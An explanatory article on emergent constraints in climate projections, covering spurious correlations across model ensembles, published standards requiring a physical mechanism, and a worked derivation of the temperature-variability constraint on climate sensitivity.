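# Requiring a physical or causal mechanism before trusting an emergent constraint

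## What an emergent constraint is and when a correlation misleads

An emergent constraint is a way of narrowing a climate projection. Researchers look for a quantity that can be measured today and that correlates, across a set of climate models, with some future change. Measuring that quantity in the real world then suggests which values of the future change are credible. The earliest documented case, from 2006, concerned how retreating snow strengthens warming. Hall, Cox and colleagues, in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, list nearly three dozen more, on topics including clouds and carbon storage.

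An emergent constraint starts from a correlation across a few dozen climate models, but such correlations also arise by chance or because the models share parts of their design. Climate scientists therefore ask for a mechanism, meaning the process by which a difference between models in one physical feature produces differences in both correlated quantities. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) likewise bases the credibility of emergent constraints on physical mechanisms and testable assumptions, not on correlation alone.

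### Why climate models give different answers

A climate model is a computer program that solves equations for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land on a grid. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, put the number of grid boxes in a typical model atmosphere at roughly four million. Many clouds are still far smaller than a box. Modellers represent processes this small with a parameterisation, a simplified formula that ties the unresolved process to quantities the model does compute. Several formulas are usually defensible, so two competent groups can start from the same physics and build models that simulate different climates.

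The differences matter most where they affect a feedback, which is a response to warming that strengthens or weakens the warming. For example, when snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which melts more snow. Feedbacks largely determine climate sensitivity. The glossary of the United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC (*AR6 WGI Annex VII*, 2021), defines climate sensitivity as the eventual change in surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. It ranged from 1.5 to 6 degrees Celsius in the models that Williamson and colleagues reviewed.

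A comparison like this requires every model to run the same experiment. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised such experiments for four decades, in numbered generations. More than 30 modelling centres should contribute to the seventh, according to *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). A set of models of the same system that run the same experiments is called an ensemble. The CMIP ensembles contain models from different groups, while a perturbed-parameter ensemble contains many versions of one model, each with different values for the uncertain constants in its formulas.

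Weather forecasters also face the problem of rival formulas, but they can forecast a hurricane, wait a week, see which models did well, and repeat. Nobody can do this for the climate of 2090, so scientists have traditionally checked how well each model reproduces today's temperatures and rainfall. Hall and colleagues report that critics have compared this procedure to a "beauty contest". A model can match today's averages and still respond wrongly to added carbon dioxide, and a model that matches them less well may better estimate some future change. Emergent constraints are an attempt to identify which features of the present climate bear on a given future change.

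### The inference, step by step

Call the measurable quantity X, the observable, and the future quantity Y, the projection. The method supposes that across the ensemble

$$Y = f(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where *f* is a function that all the models roughly share, usually a straight line, and ε is an error that is small compared with the spread in Y. This statistical relation is the emergent relationship. It becomes an emergent constraint when someone combines it with a measurement of X in the real world.

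This example uses five invented models. In each model, X is computed from a simulation of the present and Y from a simulation of the future. Fitting a line to the five pairs by least squares gives Y = 1.09 + 0.97X.

| Model | X | Y | Y on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.1 | 2.06 |
| B | 2 | 2.9 | 3.03 |
| C | 3 | 4.2 | 4.00 |
| D | 4 | 4.8 | 4.97 |
| E | 5 | 6.0 | 5.94 |

Now suppose we measure the real X and get 2. The line then gives a Y of about 3.0. Because the models scatter a little around the line and there are only five of them, the usual 95% prediction interval runs from about 2.4 to 3.7. Before the measurement, the models' values of Y ranged from 2.1 to 6.0. Although nobody has observed the future Y, models D and E now look doubtful.

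Emergent constraints are currently applied to the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. Across models, this response correlates closely with the warming each model simulates for the historical period. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) estimates a response of about 1.8 degrees using data that include the record warmth of 2023 and 2024, while some models have values above 2.4 degrees.

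The interval in the invented example assumed a perfect measurement. Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, worked out what happens without one. If all the distributions are bell-shaped, the share of the variance in Y that remains after the measurement is

$$1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + 1/\mathrm{SNR}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y across the models, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of X across the models divided by the variance of the measurement error. The invented models have a correlation of 0.995. If the measurement error is as large as the models' own spread in X, the ratio is 1 and half the variance in Y remains, in spite of the nearly perfect line. The opposite case is just as sobering. A perfect measurement combined with a correlation of 0.7, which sounds respectable, also leaves about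 half the variance, and the range for Y shrinks by less than a third.

### What one model cannot show

The relationship *f* is called "emergent" because it can't be seen in any single model. Model C supplies one point, X = 3 and Y = 4.2, which doesn't show what Y would have been had X been 2. We can estimate the slope only by comparing C with A, B, D and E.

The method depends on models being wrong. Williamson and colleagues point out that if modellers knew every equation and could solve it exactly, all the models would produce identical output and emergent relationships would disappear. The spread in X that makes a line visible comes from modellers' different choices about processes they could not compute.

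The line describes how models differ from one another. Using it to estimate a real-world value assumes that the real world lies on the same line, with the same scatter. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, explain that the standard calculation treats reality as one more model from the ensemble, with no natural process missing from all the models. They call this assumption indefensible. In their alternative, the real slope and intercept are centred on the models' values but have their own uncertainty, which depends on how much confidence one has in the physics behind the line.

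Suppose that, in the invented example, the Earth's true line passes through the middle of the five points, at X = 3 and Y = 4, but has a slope of 0.5. A measured X of 2 then implies a Y of 3.5, not 3.0, and statistics on models A to E could not reveal the mistake. Real constraints may contain this kind of error. For example, many models until recently left out the nitrogen cycle on land. A shortage of nitrogen can limit how much extra carbon dioxide increases plant growth, so a constraint built on those models may overestimate how much carbon the land will store.

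### How chance produces a convincing line

The line across the models may reflect chance rather than anything real about them. By convention, researchers call a correlation statistically significant at the 95% level if unrelated quantities would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. That standard is reasonable for a single test, but the risk of a false positive grows with each additional test. Suppose a researcher tries five candidate observables, all unrelated to Y. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five correctly come out negative is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the probability of at least one false positive is about 23%. With fourteen observables, it exceeds 50%.

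A researcher studying rainfall can easily test fourteen possible relations by switching between hourly extremes, seasonal totals and decadal trends, and between latitude bands. Someone who adjusts these choices until a relation appears has run many tests, even if the published article reports only one.

Small ensembles make strong chance correlations more likely. Williamson and colleagues built a toy ensemble in which each "model" was a random number generator with 100 output variables, giving 4,950 pairs with no real connection between them. Under standard theory, with five models, one pair in twenty would have a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, which amounts to about 250 pairs. With 30 models, the one-in-twenty threshold falls to 0.36. They note that this case is deliberately extreme, because real climate models obey physical laws and their outputs are consistent with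 one another. But the CMIP ensembles have typically held only about 10 to 40 models, and each model produces far more than 100 variables.

Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, ran the search on 28 real models from the fifth generation of CMIP. They correlated climate sensitivity with 41,741 measures of the present climate: averages, year-to-year variability and seasonal swings of 48 variables, over various latitudes, seasons and heights. As a control, they replaced the 28 climate sensitivities with random numbers and repeated the search 1,000 times.

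The first result looked like a success, because more measures had a correlation above 0.7 with the true sensitivities than with nearly all of the random sets. But the team went on to show that the control contained an error. Some of the 28 models are closely related. If two models are near copies, their climates and sensitivities both match, so a coincidental relationship that fits one will also fit the other. The random sets lacked this similarity because each copy got its own random number. Strong correlations were therefore less likely to arise by chance in the control than in the real ensemble.

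To correct this, they combined the related models into a smaller set of statistically independent ones and ran the comparison again. The number of strong correlations stayed below the 95% threshold for random data however many independent models they assumed, so chance could explain all 41,741 relations.

Caldwell and colleagues note that some of the strong correlations may be real, and they recommend the list as a starting point for physical study. Weak but real relations could also go unnoticed among the thousands of accidental ones. Still, a strong correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a search of this archive will turn up strong predictors of climate sensitivity whether or not any of them has a physical basis. They consider an ordinary significance test sufficient if a physical explanation came first and prompted a single test, but the same test means much less if the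 correlation came first.

Shared equations, as well as chance, can produce a misleading correlation. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, the versions of the model share most of their equations, so a relation written into those equations will appear in every version, however large the ensemble. Williamson and colleagues describe a feedback from heat trapped by clouds that correlated strongly with climate sensitivity across versions of a single British model. The correlation was absent in ensembles of models from different groups, and adding more versions of the British model would only have made it look more secure.

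Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, suggest that misleading correlations can also arise between two quantities that respond to the same external forcing, such as rising greenhouse gases. An observable that tracks the effect of the forcing well will predict almost anything else that responds to it, whether or not the two have an obvious physical link. They think this might explain why researchers have found so many spurious constraints. Their theory deals with how responses unfold over time within one system, so it can at most partly explain correlations between models. If it applies, though, a relation could appear in every new ensemble and still be little evidence of a direct connection between X and Y.

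### The same inference for language models

People who evaluate language models often reason in a similar way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, on which evaluators score language models. Evaluators usually want to know whether a model can do something nobody has yet tested it on, such as maintaining an unfamiliar program for a month. They therefore treat the score as a sign of a latent capability, which is an ability they infer from scores rather than observe directly.

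In the terms used above, X is the benchmark score, Y is performance on the untested task, and the ensemble is a set of earlier language models for which both have been measured. An evaluator fits a line across those models, scores the new model on the benchmark, and reads off a predicted range for its performance on the task. Work on observational scaling laws does this explicitly. More often people do it informally, as when someone sees a high score on programming puzzles and concludes that the model would be a good programmer.

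The language-model version looks safer in one respect, because a new language model is another language model, whereas the climate scientist has to treat the Earth as one more climate model, which it is not. But the new model may still be a poor match for the earlier ones. If its developers trained it on the benchmark's questions, its score could rise with no change in its performance on the untested task, and the line fitted to the earlier models would then overestimate Y.

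## What a mechanism adds and the standard it must meet

Whether to trust the line relating X and Y for a new case depends on what produced the relationship. If a mechanism produced it, X and Y share a cause, and simple algebra shows what this adds to the correlation.

### A shared cause in two equations

Let θ (theta) be the strength of the causal process in a given model, for example how much brighter snow is than the ground beneath it. Measure every quantity as a departure from its average across the ensemble, and suppose that

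$$X = a\theta + u, \qquad Y = b\theta + v.$$

The constants *a* and *b* are the effects of the process on X and on Y. The terms *u* and *v* hold everything else that makes the models differ. For the moment, assume they have no correlation with θ or with each other. Solving the first equation for θ and putting the result into the second gives

$$Y = \frac{b}{a}X + \left(v - \frac{b}{a}u\right).$$

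The models therefore scatter around a line with slope *b/a*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a model whose process is one unit stronger than average has an X two units above average and a Y one unit above average, so the slope is one half.

A least-squares fit doesn't return exactly *b/a*, because *u* adds spread to X that has no counterpart in Y. The fitted slope is

$$\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma_u^2/(a^2\sigma_\theta^2)},$$

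where σ² stands for a variance across the ensemble. If *u* has a quarter of the variance of *aθ*, the fitted slope drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The flatter line is still the right one for guessing another model's Y from its X. But anyone who derives *b/a* from physics should expect the ensemble to show a slope somewhat closer to zero.

With a shared cause, the slope is the ratio *b/a* of two physical effects, and someone could in principle work out each effect separately. The shared cause also gives a reason to expect the Earth to lie near the line, provided that the process affects X and Y about as strongly in nature as in the models and that nature's *u* and *v* are not unusually large. Nobody needs to know the Earth's own θ. If the Earth's true slope were 0.5, compared with 0.97 in the models, that would mean its *b/a* differs from theirs.

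All this assumed that *u* and *v* are unrelated. If they are not, the covariance of X and Y is

$$ab\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \mathrm{cov}(u,v),$$

and the ensemble reveals only the sum. The second term can produce a tight line even when the process has no effect on Y at all. Shared code is one way to get a large second term.

### A line that comes from shared code

Take six invented models from two lineages. Within a lineage, each group started from the same ancestral program and made small changes to it.

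| Lineage | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| First | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| First | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Second | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The correlation across the six is 0.99. Under the standard significance test, unrelated quantities would correlate this strongly about one time in 7,000.

Suppose the programmers of the first ancestor chose a cloud formula that makes X about 1 and, for separate reasons, an ocean formula that makes Y about 2. The programmers of the second ancestor chose different formulas for both. Their successors copied these formulas, so X and Y are correlated across the six models even though neither formula affects the other quantity. The test failed because it treated the six models as independent when there were really only two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Within each lineage the correlation is −0.5, but three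 models are far too few to support a conclusion.

If the real X is 3, the measurement supports the second lineage's cloud formula but not its ocean formula, which determines Y. Putting that cloud formula into a model from the first lineage would raise X to 3 but leave Y at 2, about two units below the line. If X and Y shared the cause θ, changing θ would change both.

Real ensembles contain a good deal of this duplication. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, cite an analysis in which a quarter to a half of the fifth-generation CMIP models were functionally redundant. But common ancestry does not rule out a mechanism. The inherited cloud formula might really drive both X and Y. The ensemble would still contain only two independent models, so its statistics would provide almost no evidence, but a physicist who traced the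 formula's effects through the code could have good grounds for trusting the fitted relationship.

### Southern-hemisphere radiation and climate sensitivity

The southern hemisphere once seemed to offer a constraint on climate sensitivity that had a physical explanation. The hemisphere is mostly ocean, and open water is dark, so the amount of sunlight the hemisphere reflects depends heavily on clouds. In *Simulation of present-day and twenty-first-century energy budgets of the southern oceans*, Trenberth and Fasullo (2010) found that climate models had serious cloud errors there and generally let too much sunlight into the ocean. Models with larger energy errors tended to have lower climate sensitivity, and only the more sensitive models fell within the range of observations.

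Their explanation was that models differ in how much cloud they can add over the Southern Ocean. In the models' projections, storm tracks there strengthen and move towards the pole, and cloud increases, which limits warming by reflecting sunlight. In nature, cloud already covers most of this region, so a large increase may be impossible. A model that starts with too little cloud can add more than a model with realistic cloud, and so warms less than it should. In the notation above, θ would be today's cloud deficit, with a positive effect on the energy error and a negative effect on climate sensitivity.

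The original correlation between the energy error and climate sensitivity was −0.73 across 13 models from the third generation of CMIP. In 2017, Caldwell and colleagues recomputed it and got −0.56 for 12 models of that generation and −0.22 for 27 models of the next. Squaring these correlations shows that the energy error accounted for about 53% of the variation in climate sensitivity in the original sample and about 5% in the new generation.

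Grise, Polvani and Fasullo (2015), in *Reexamining the relationship between climate sensitivity and the Southern Hemisphere radiation budget*, had already looked for a physical explanation for the link between the Southern Ocean and climate sensitivity and found none. The link appeared only in models whose clouds over the southern subtropics, much nearer the equator, are unrealistically bright. According to Caldwell and colleagues, most of the older models have this bias but only half of the newer ones do, and in the older models the subtropics contributed as much to the correlation as the Southern Ocean did.

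They conclude that the connection between the two regions' clouds seems to be an artifact of tuning, the adjustment of uncertain constants until a model reproduces some observed total, such as the sunlight the whole planet reflects. Because the total must match, an error in one region's clouds can offset an error in another's, even though no process in the atmosphere connects them. This is another source of the cov(*u*, *v*) term, which here comes from modellers' habits rather than copied code.

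The new generation of models alone would not have settled the matter, because a genuine relation can fade in a new ensemble when the models change, or by chance when the sample is small. The work on subtropical clouds is more persuasive because it explains why the correlation existed before and why it disappeared.

It also led to a better candidate. Grise and colleagues point to the subtropical regions where sheets of low cloud break up into scattered clouds. Many models lose cloud there as carbon dioxide increases, and losing brighter clouds lets in more sunlight, so models with brighter subtropical clouds today warm more. This relation held in both generations of models. Trenberth and Fasullo's inference from the Southern Ocean cloud error to climate sensitivity failed, but their observation that models have too little cloud there still stands because it didn't depend on the correlation.

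### The case for mechanisms, and a drug trial against it

Philosophers use the term extrapolation for applying a result from one population to another, such as from the models to the Earth. Social scientists call it external validity, as Russo (2009) notes in *Comparative process tracing*. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give an example of the same difficulty in medicine. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but then killed a significant number of elderly patients in ordinary use.

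Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that health scientists base causal claims on two kinds of evidence, physical mechanisms and statistical dependence. A correlation may be due to chance or a third factor, and a real mechanism may have little effect because another mechanism counteracts it.

When extrapolating from one population to another, knowing the mechanism can help identify which differences between them matter. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that gave mothers health education and their children extra food. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had almost no effect. Families there often used the food to replace meals rather than add to them. In rural Bangladesh, men did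 the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home, so educating the mother did not change what the child ate. This could not have been predicted from the Tamil Nadu statistics, but someone who knew that the programme worked through mothers' control over food would have known to ask whether mothers in Bangladesh had that control.

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel described a problem with this reasoning, which he called the extrapolator's circle. To show that a mechanism works the same way in the target as in the population studied, one has to know how it works in the target, but someone who knew that would not need the study. Similarly, a scientist who already knew how the Earth's clouds will respond to a century of warming would not need a relationship fitted across thirty models to predict it.

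*Models and mechanisms*, an article on extrapolating from animals to people, argues that a method of extrapolation must justify the inference even when the two populations differ in causally relevant respects and information about the target population is limited. In Steel's proposal, comparative process tracing, researchers first reconstruct the mechanism stage by stage in the population they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Comparing a late stage can often replace comparing several earlier ones, because an early difference matters only if it causes a difference later in the chain.

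This approach suits climate models fairly well. The first step is easier than in medicine because researchers can read a model's equations and switch parts of it off, which they cannot do to a patient. For the second step, they can check some stages against present-day observations, such as how reflective snow is or how clouds change in a warm month. They cannot check the final stage, the response in 2090, so they have to argue that nothing new will intervene before then.

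Howick and colleagues doubt that mechanisms deserve this much trust. Their main example concerns drugs for irregular heartbeat. Extra beats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and certain drugs suppress them, so doctors expected those drugs to save lives. A trial then randomly assigned 1,827 heart-attack patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. After ten months, the investigators stopped the drugs. Among patients given either of two of the drugs, 4.5% had died of irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had triggered another mechanism that nobody had suspected.

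Comparing stages might not have helped, because the deaths came through a causal chain that nobody had identified. Howick and colleagues also point out that researchers often establish mechanisms under laboratory conditions that do not hold elsewhere, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. They accept that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation once a user has dealt with these difficulties, but they think nothing can solve it entirely.

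Some epidemiologists go further. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "black box" stance, on which they can and should infer causes from their data without first identifying a mechanism. This stance is much harder to adopt in climate science. Correlation alone counts for less there because climate scientists have seen Y only in models, whereas epidemiologists have seen the outcome in people. Even so, the heart drugs show that a plausible, well-informed mechanism can be wrong about the outcome that matters.

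### Two published standards

Climate scientists have tried to define how much explanation an emergent constraint needs. Stephen Klein and Alex Hall proposed one set of criteria in 2015, in a review of constraints on cloud feedbacks. Hall, Klein and two colleagues proposed another in 2019.

Klein and Hall sort proposed emergent constraints into three grades. A potential constraint is only a correlation, a promising one comes with a specific physical explanation, and a confirmed one also has evidence that the explanation is credible. In 2015 they rated the snow constraint as confirmed and three low-cloud constraints as promising. They rated the other cloud constraints as only potential, mainly because these lacked even the beginnings of a convincing explanation.

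Klein and Hall's first and by far most important criterion is a strong physical basis. The explanation must show how differences in model structure produce spread in both X and Y, and why a relation on the short timescale of X should also hold on the long timescale of Y. Ideally, it identifies particular formulas or constants in the models and accounts for the spread quantitatively. They then ask for evidence that the process is at work in the ensemble, either from detailed model output or from experiments that alter the process. Without this evidence, a model might match the observed X only because its errors cancel.

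When the explanation is incomplete, a secondary criterion is whether the relation holds across different ensembles. A relation that appears among versions of a single model but not across the CMIP models deserves suspicion. One that appears across the CMIP models but not among versions of a single model is less of a problem, but only if someone can show that those versions vary the relevant process too little to reveal it.

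The other condition is that neither X nor Y should obviously depend on several processes. Suppose two processes with strengths θ₁ and θ₂ give X = θ₁ + θ₂ and Y = θ₁ + 3θ₂, and both strengths are 1 in nature. The real X is then 2 and the real Y is 4. A model with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0 matches the observed X exactly, but its Y is only 2. Climate sensitivity depends on many feedbacks, so Klein and Hall think it is inappropriate to look for an emergent constraint on it. They would rather constrain the feedbacks one by one.

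Caldwell, Klein and colleagues later judged this rule "probably unworkable" because feedbacks correlate with one another across models, so no observable can correlate with climate sensitivity through just one of them. They ask instead that one feedback dominate. A constraint on one small process is easier to explain but may do little to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity, the number most people want. Caldwell and colleagues tried two constraints on high-latitude clouds and dropped both because they correlated poorly with climate sensitivity.

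Hall and colleagues reduce the grades to two, proposed and confirmed. A proposed constraint has strong statistics but no strong explanation, and perhaps not even an intuitive reason to expect the two variables to be linked. Their example is a common fault in climate models, a misplaced band of tropical rain, which correlates with climate sensitivity for no obvious reason. A constraint is confirmed when researchers have documented that the relation arises from a mechanism at work in the ensemble. Hall and colleagues add that probably no constraint can be completely confirmed, so in practice there are degrees of confirmation.

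A plausible mechanism is the first of three indicators that help confirm a relation, and its plausibility is a matter of expert judgement. For instance, clouds outside the tropics become more reflective as they warm, and models that show this strongly in today's climate also show it strongly under climate change. The proposed reason is that warming turns cloud ice into liquid. Liquid drops are typically smaller than ice particles and fall out as rain less efficiently, so the cloud becomes thicker and brighter. When researchers first proposed this constraint, nobody had shown that the process caused the spread among models, but it agreed with what was already known about clouds.

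To verify a mechanism, researchers may trace through the models' output how differences in X lead to differences in Y, or derive the relation from simplified equations that keep only the dominant terms. Hall and colleagues expect verification to be easiest when the same feedback shapes both X and Y and only the timescale differs, as with snow that melts each spring and snow that retreats over a century.

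Out-of-sample testing, the remaining indicator, does not require naming a mechanism. If a relation found in one ensemble reappears in another, chance becomes a less likely explanation, just as it would if the original ensemble had been larger. The ensembles are never fully independent, because each generation of models builds on the last. Hall and colleagues still treat failure on this test as a strong sign that the constraint cannot be confirmed.

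| | Klein and Hall, 2015 | Hall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Potential, promising, confirmed | Proposed, confirmed, with degrees between |
| Plausible but unverified explanation | Earns the middle grade | Counts as a first indicator |
| Reappearance in a new ensemble | Subsidiary to the physical explanation | A main indicator, alongside verification |
| Constraints on climate sensitivity | Inappropriate to seek | Acceptable, but harder to confirm |
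| Correlation with no explanation | Does not deserve the plain name | A proposed emergent constraint |

The difference over new ensembles matters for a relation that Volodin reported in 2008. In 18 models of the third CMIP generation, the contrast in cloudiness between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes had a correlation of −0.82 with climate sensitivity. Caldwell and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 in 27 models of the next generation, so the relation also held in new data. But they call Volodin's explanation dubious. It attributes the contrast to sea temperature, while large-scale atmospheric circulation also affects where clouds form. The relation therefore passes one of the two main tests in the later standard. The earlier standard treats success on new ensembles as secondary, so the relation still lacks the main requirement, a credible mechanism.

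The earlier standard seems safer on this point. A relation that reappears in a new generation of models is less likely to be due to chance, but copied code and persistent tuning habits can also pass from one generation to the next. In the two-lineage example, a new generation descended from the same two ancestors would reproduce the line perfectly. Volodin's relation may still be sound, and its persistence is a good reason to look for the mechanism.

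Klein and Hall hold that a correlation should not be called an emergent constraint without a plausible physical explanation, though their label for the lowest grade, "potential emergent constraint", softens this a little. Hall and colleagues use the term "proposed emergent constraint" and defend publishing proposed constraints early. They argue that publication gives other scientists an incentive to look for the mechanism, and that some real relations may be so complex that verifying them takes years. The community can later demote a constraint if its explanation proves faulty, or discard it if the relation proves accidental.

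Publishing correlations early adds to the problem of unreported tests, even if the correlations are demoted. Caldwell and colleagues point out that even careful researchers tend to report strong correlations and not weak ones. They also found that six of the 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity they examined lacked a mechanism clear enough to test. They recommend treating those six as not credible until somebody understands them, though they too regard finding such relations as a natural first step. The two positions are compatible if researchers who publish an unexplained correlation say that it is unexplained and report how many others they tried.

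### What a stated mechanism must specify

Both standards require judging whether an explanation is good enough, which is hard when the explanation is vague. For example, "clouds respond to warming" is plausible but would fit almost any result. A mechanism that others can test needs to specify the following.

1. The process, and the chain of steps by which it acts. If possible, this should lead to a particular formula or constant in the models. For the brightening clouds, the chain runs from warmer air to less ice and more liquid, then to less efficient rain, and finally to a thicker cloud that reflects more sunlight.

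2. The source of the spread in X. A process can be essential to X and still explain none of the differences between models, if every model represents it identically. All the fifth-generation CMIP models simulate the brightening, so the question is why some simulate much more of it than others. In 2015 Klein and Hall saw three possible contributors: the change from ice to liquid, the extra water that a cloud holds in warmer air, and mixing with the dry air above. They wanted further research to separate them.

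3. The source of the spread in Y, which has to be the same process. The explanation should also give the sign of the relation and preferably a rough size for *b/a*. If the ice-to-liquid change causes most of the spread in today's brightening but mixing causes most of the spread in the future, the proposed mechanism does not account for the line.

4. The timescales on which the relation holds. One old proposal used the size of the seasonal temperature swing to predict climate sensitivity, on the grounds that both are responses to a change in heating. But surface temperature also depends on processes slower than a season, such as ocean circulation, so Caldwell and colleagues expected only a weak link. The correlation was 0.40 in the first CMIP generation, −0.36 in the third and 0.35 in the fifth. Fast processes are better candidates, because they have time to run their course in both settings.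 They can still have limits: a cloud that has no ice left cannot brighten by converting more of it.

5. What would refute it. For the clouds, one such result would be that altering the ice-to-liquid formula changes today's brightening but leaves the future brightening as it was. Trenberth and Fasullo's explanation was specific enough to fail in this way. It placed the cause over the Southern Ocean, and half of the correlation turned out to come from the subtropics.

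## Deriving the relation from a simplified physical model

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by deriving the relation between X and Y from a model simple enough to solve on paper, then checking whether the complex climate models follow it. *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (Cox, Huntingford and Williamson, 2018) did this for climate sensitivity. Its observable describes how the global average temperature fluctuates from year to year. In a warm year the planet loses extra heat to space, which pulls the temperature back towards normal. The same heat loss eventually halts the warming from added carbon dioxide. If the pull is weak, random fluctuations should be larger and last longer, and the eventual warming should be greater.

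### From an energy balance to a formula

Treat the Earth's surface as a single box whose temperature differs from normal by T. In a model that Klaus Hasselmann published in 1976,

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - \lambda T.$$

Here Q is the extra energy entering the box, in watts per square metre, and C is the box's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The constant λ (lambda) is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, with all feedbacks included. A feedback that strengthens warming makes λ smaller.

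Doubling carbon dioxide raises Q by a fixed amount, Q₂ₓ. The temperature then climbs until λT equals Q₂ₓ, so climate sensitivity is S = Q₂ₓ/λ. If Q₂ₓ is 3.6 and λ is 1.2, the sensitivity is 3 degrees.

For year-to-year fluctuations, suppose instead that Q is white noise, a series of random pushes from the weather in which each push is unrelated to the ones before. Let σ_Q be their strength. The effect of each push fades by the factor e^(−λt/C) after t years, and today's temperature is the sum of what remains of all past pushes. Because the pushes are independent, their variances add up:

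$$\sigma_T^2 = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{C^2}\int_0^\infty e^{-2\lambda t/C}\,dt = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{2\lambda C}.$$

The other quantity we need is the lag-one autocorrelation α, the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. After a year, a fraction e^(−λ/C) of today's departure from normal is left, and the new pushes have no connection with it. So

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda/C}.$$

Neither equation gives λ by itself, because C is unknown. But the second implies that C = λ/(−ln α). Putting this into the first and solving for λ gives

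$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\alpha}{2}}, \qquad S = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{Q_{2x}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}}.$$

Anyone with a temperature record can calculate Ψ (psi). Suppose the yearly temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and an autocorrelation of 0.4. Then −ln 0.4 is 0.916, its square root is 0.957, and Ψ is 0.1/0.957, or 0.104 degrees. With the same standard deviation and an autocorrelation of 0.6, Ψ would be 0.140 degrees. Fluctuations of the same size that last longer imply a higher sensitivity.

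### The assumption about noise

The formula makes S proportional to Ψ only if the ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q is nearly the same in every model. Substituting the theoretical values of σ_T and α into the definition of Ψ shows why:

$$\Psi = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}.$$

A large Ψ can therefore mean a weak pull back to normal or just noisy weather.

Two models with a λ of 1.2 and a Q₂ₓ of 3.6 both have a sensitivity of 3 degrees. If the weather noise, σ_Q, is 0.40 in the first model, its Ψ is 0.236. If σ_Q is 20% higher in the second, at 0.48, its Ψ is 0.283. Someone who applies the first model's slope of 12.7 to both will conclude that the second has a sensitivity of 3.6 degrees, which is too high by 20%, the same percentage as the difference in noise.

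The Earth could differ from the models in the same way. If its weather noise were 20% weaker than theirs, its Ψ would be lower than that of a model with the same sensitivity, and a line fitted to the models would underestimate future warming.

In the shared-cause equations, differences in σ_Q belong to *u*, the part of X that does not depend on the proposed cause. If these differences are unrelated to sensitivity, they add scatter and flatten the line. If noisier models also tend to have lower sensitivity, the differences can hide the relation completely.

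### The result from 16 models

The formula can't give the Earth's sensitivity directly. Nobody can observe Q₂ₓ, and Cox and colleagues considered the satellite record of the planet's energy balance too short for a reliable estimate of σ_Q. *What could we learn about climate sensitivity from variability* (Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to do without climate models. In 2007, Schwartz tried to diagnose sensitivity from the observed temperature record using the one-box model. Several researchers strongly criticized his method, showing that it did not reliably recover the sensitivities of climate models.

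Cox and colleagues used the theory to choose the observable and estimated the slope from an ensemble of climate models. They used simulations of 1880 to 2016 from 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. To separate fluctuations from long-term warming, they removed a linear trend within a moving 55-year window, calculated Ψ from the remainder, and averaged the results. Ψ had a correlation of 0.77 with climate sensitivity across the models.

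The observed Ψ fell among the values for the less sensitive models. Combining it with the fitted line gave a central estimate of 2.8 degrees, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 and a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.0. The IPCC's likely range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, so a single observable greatly reduced the uncertainty.

The theory also passed a seemingly demanding numerical test. Cox and colleagues used the variability of the energy flow at the top of the atmosphere as a stand-in for σ_Q and put the average ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q at about 8.7. With that ratio, the theory predicts a slope of 12.2, and the fitted slope was 12.1.

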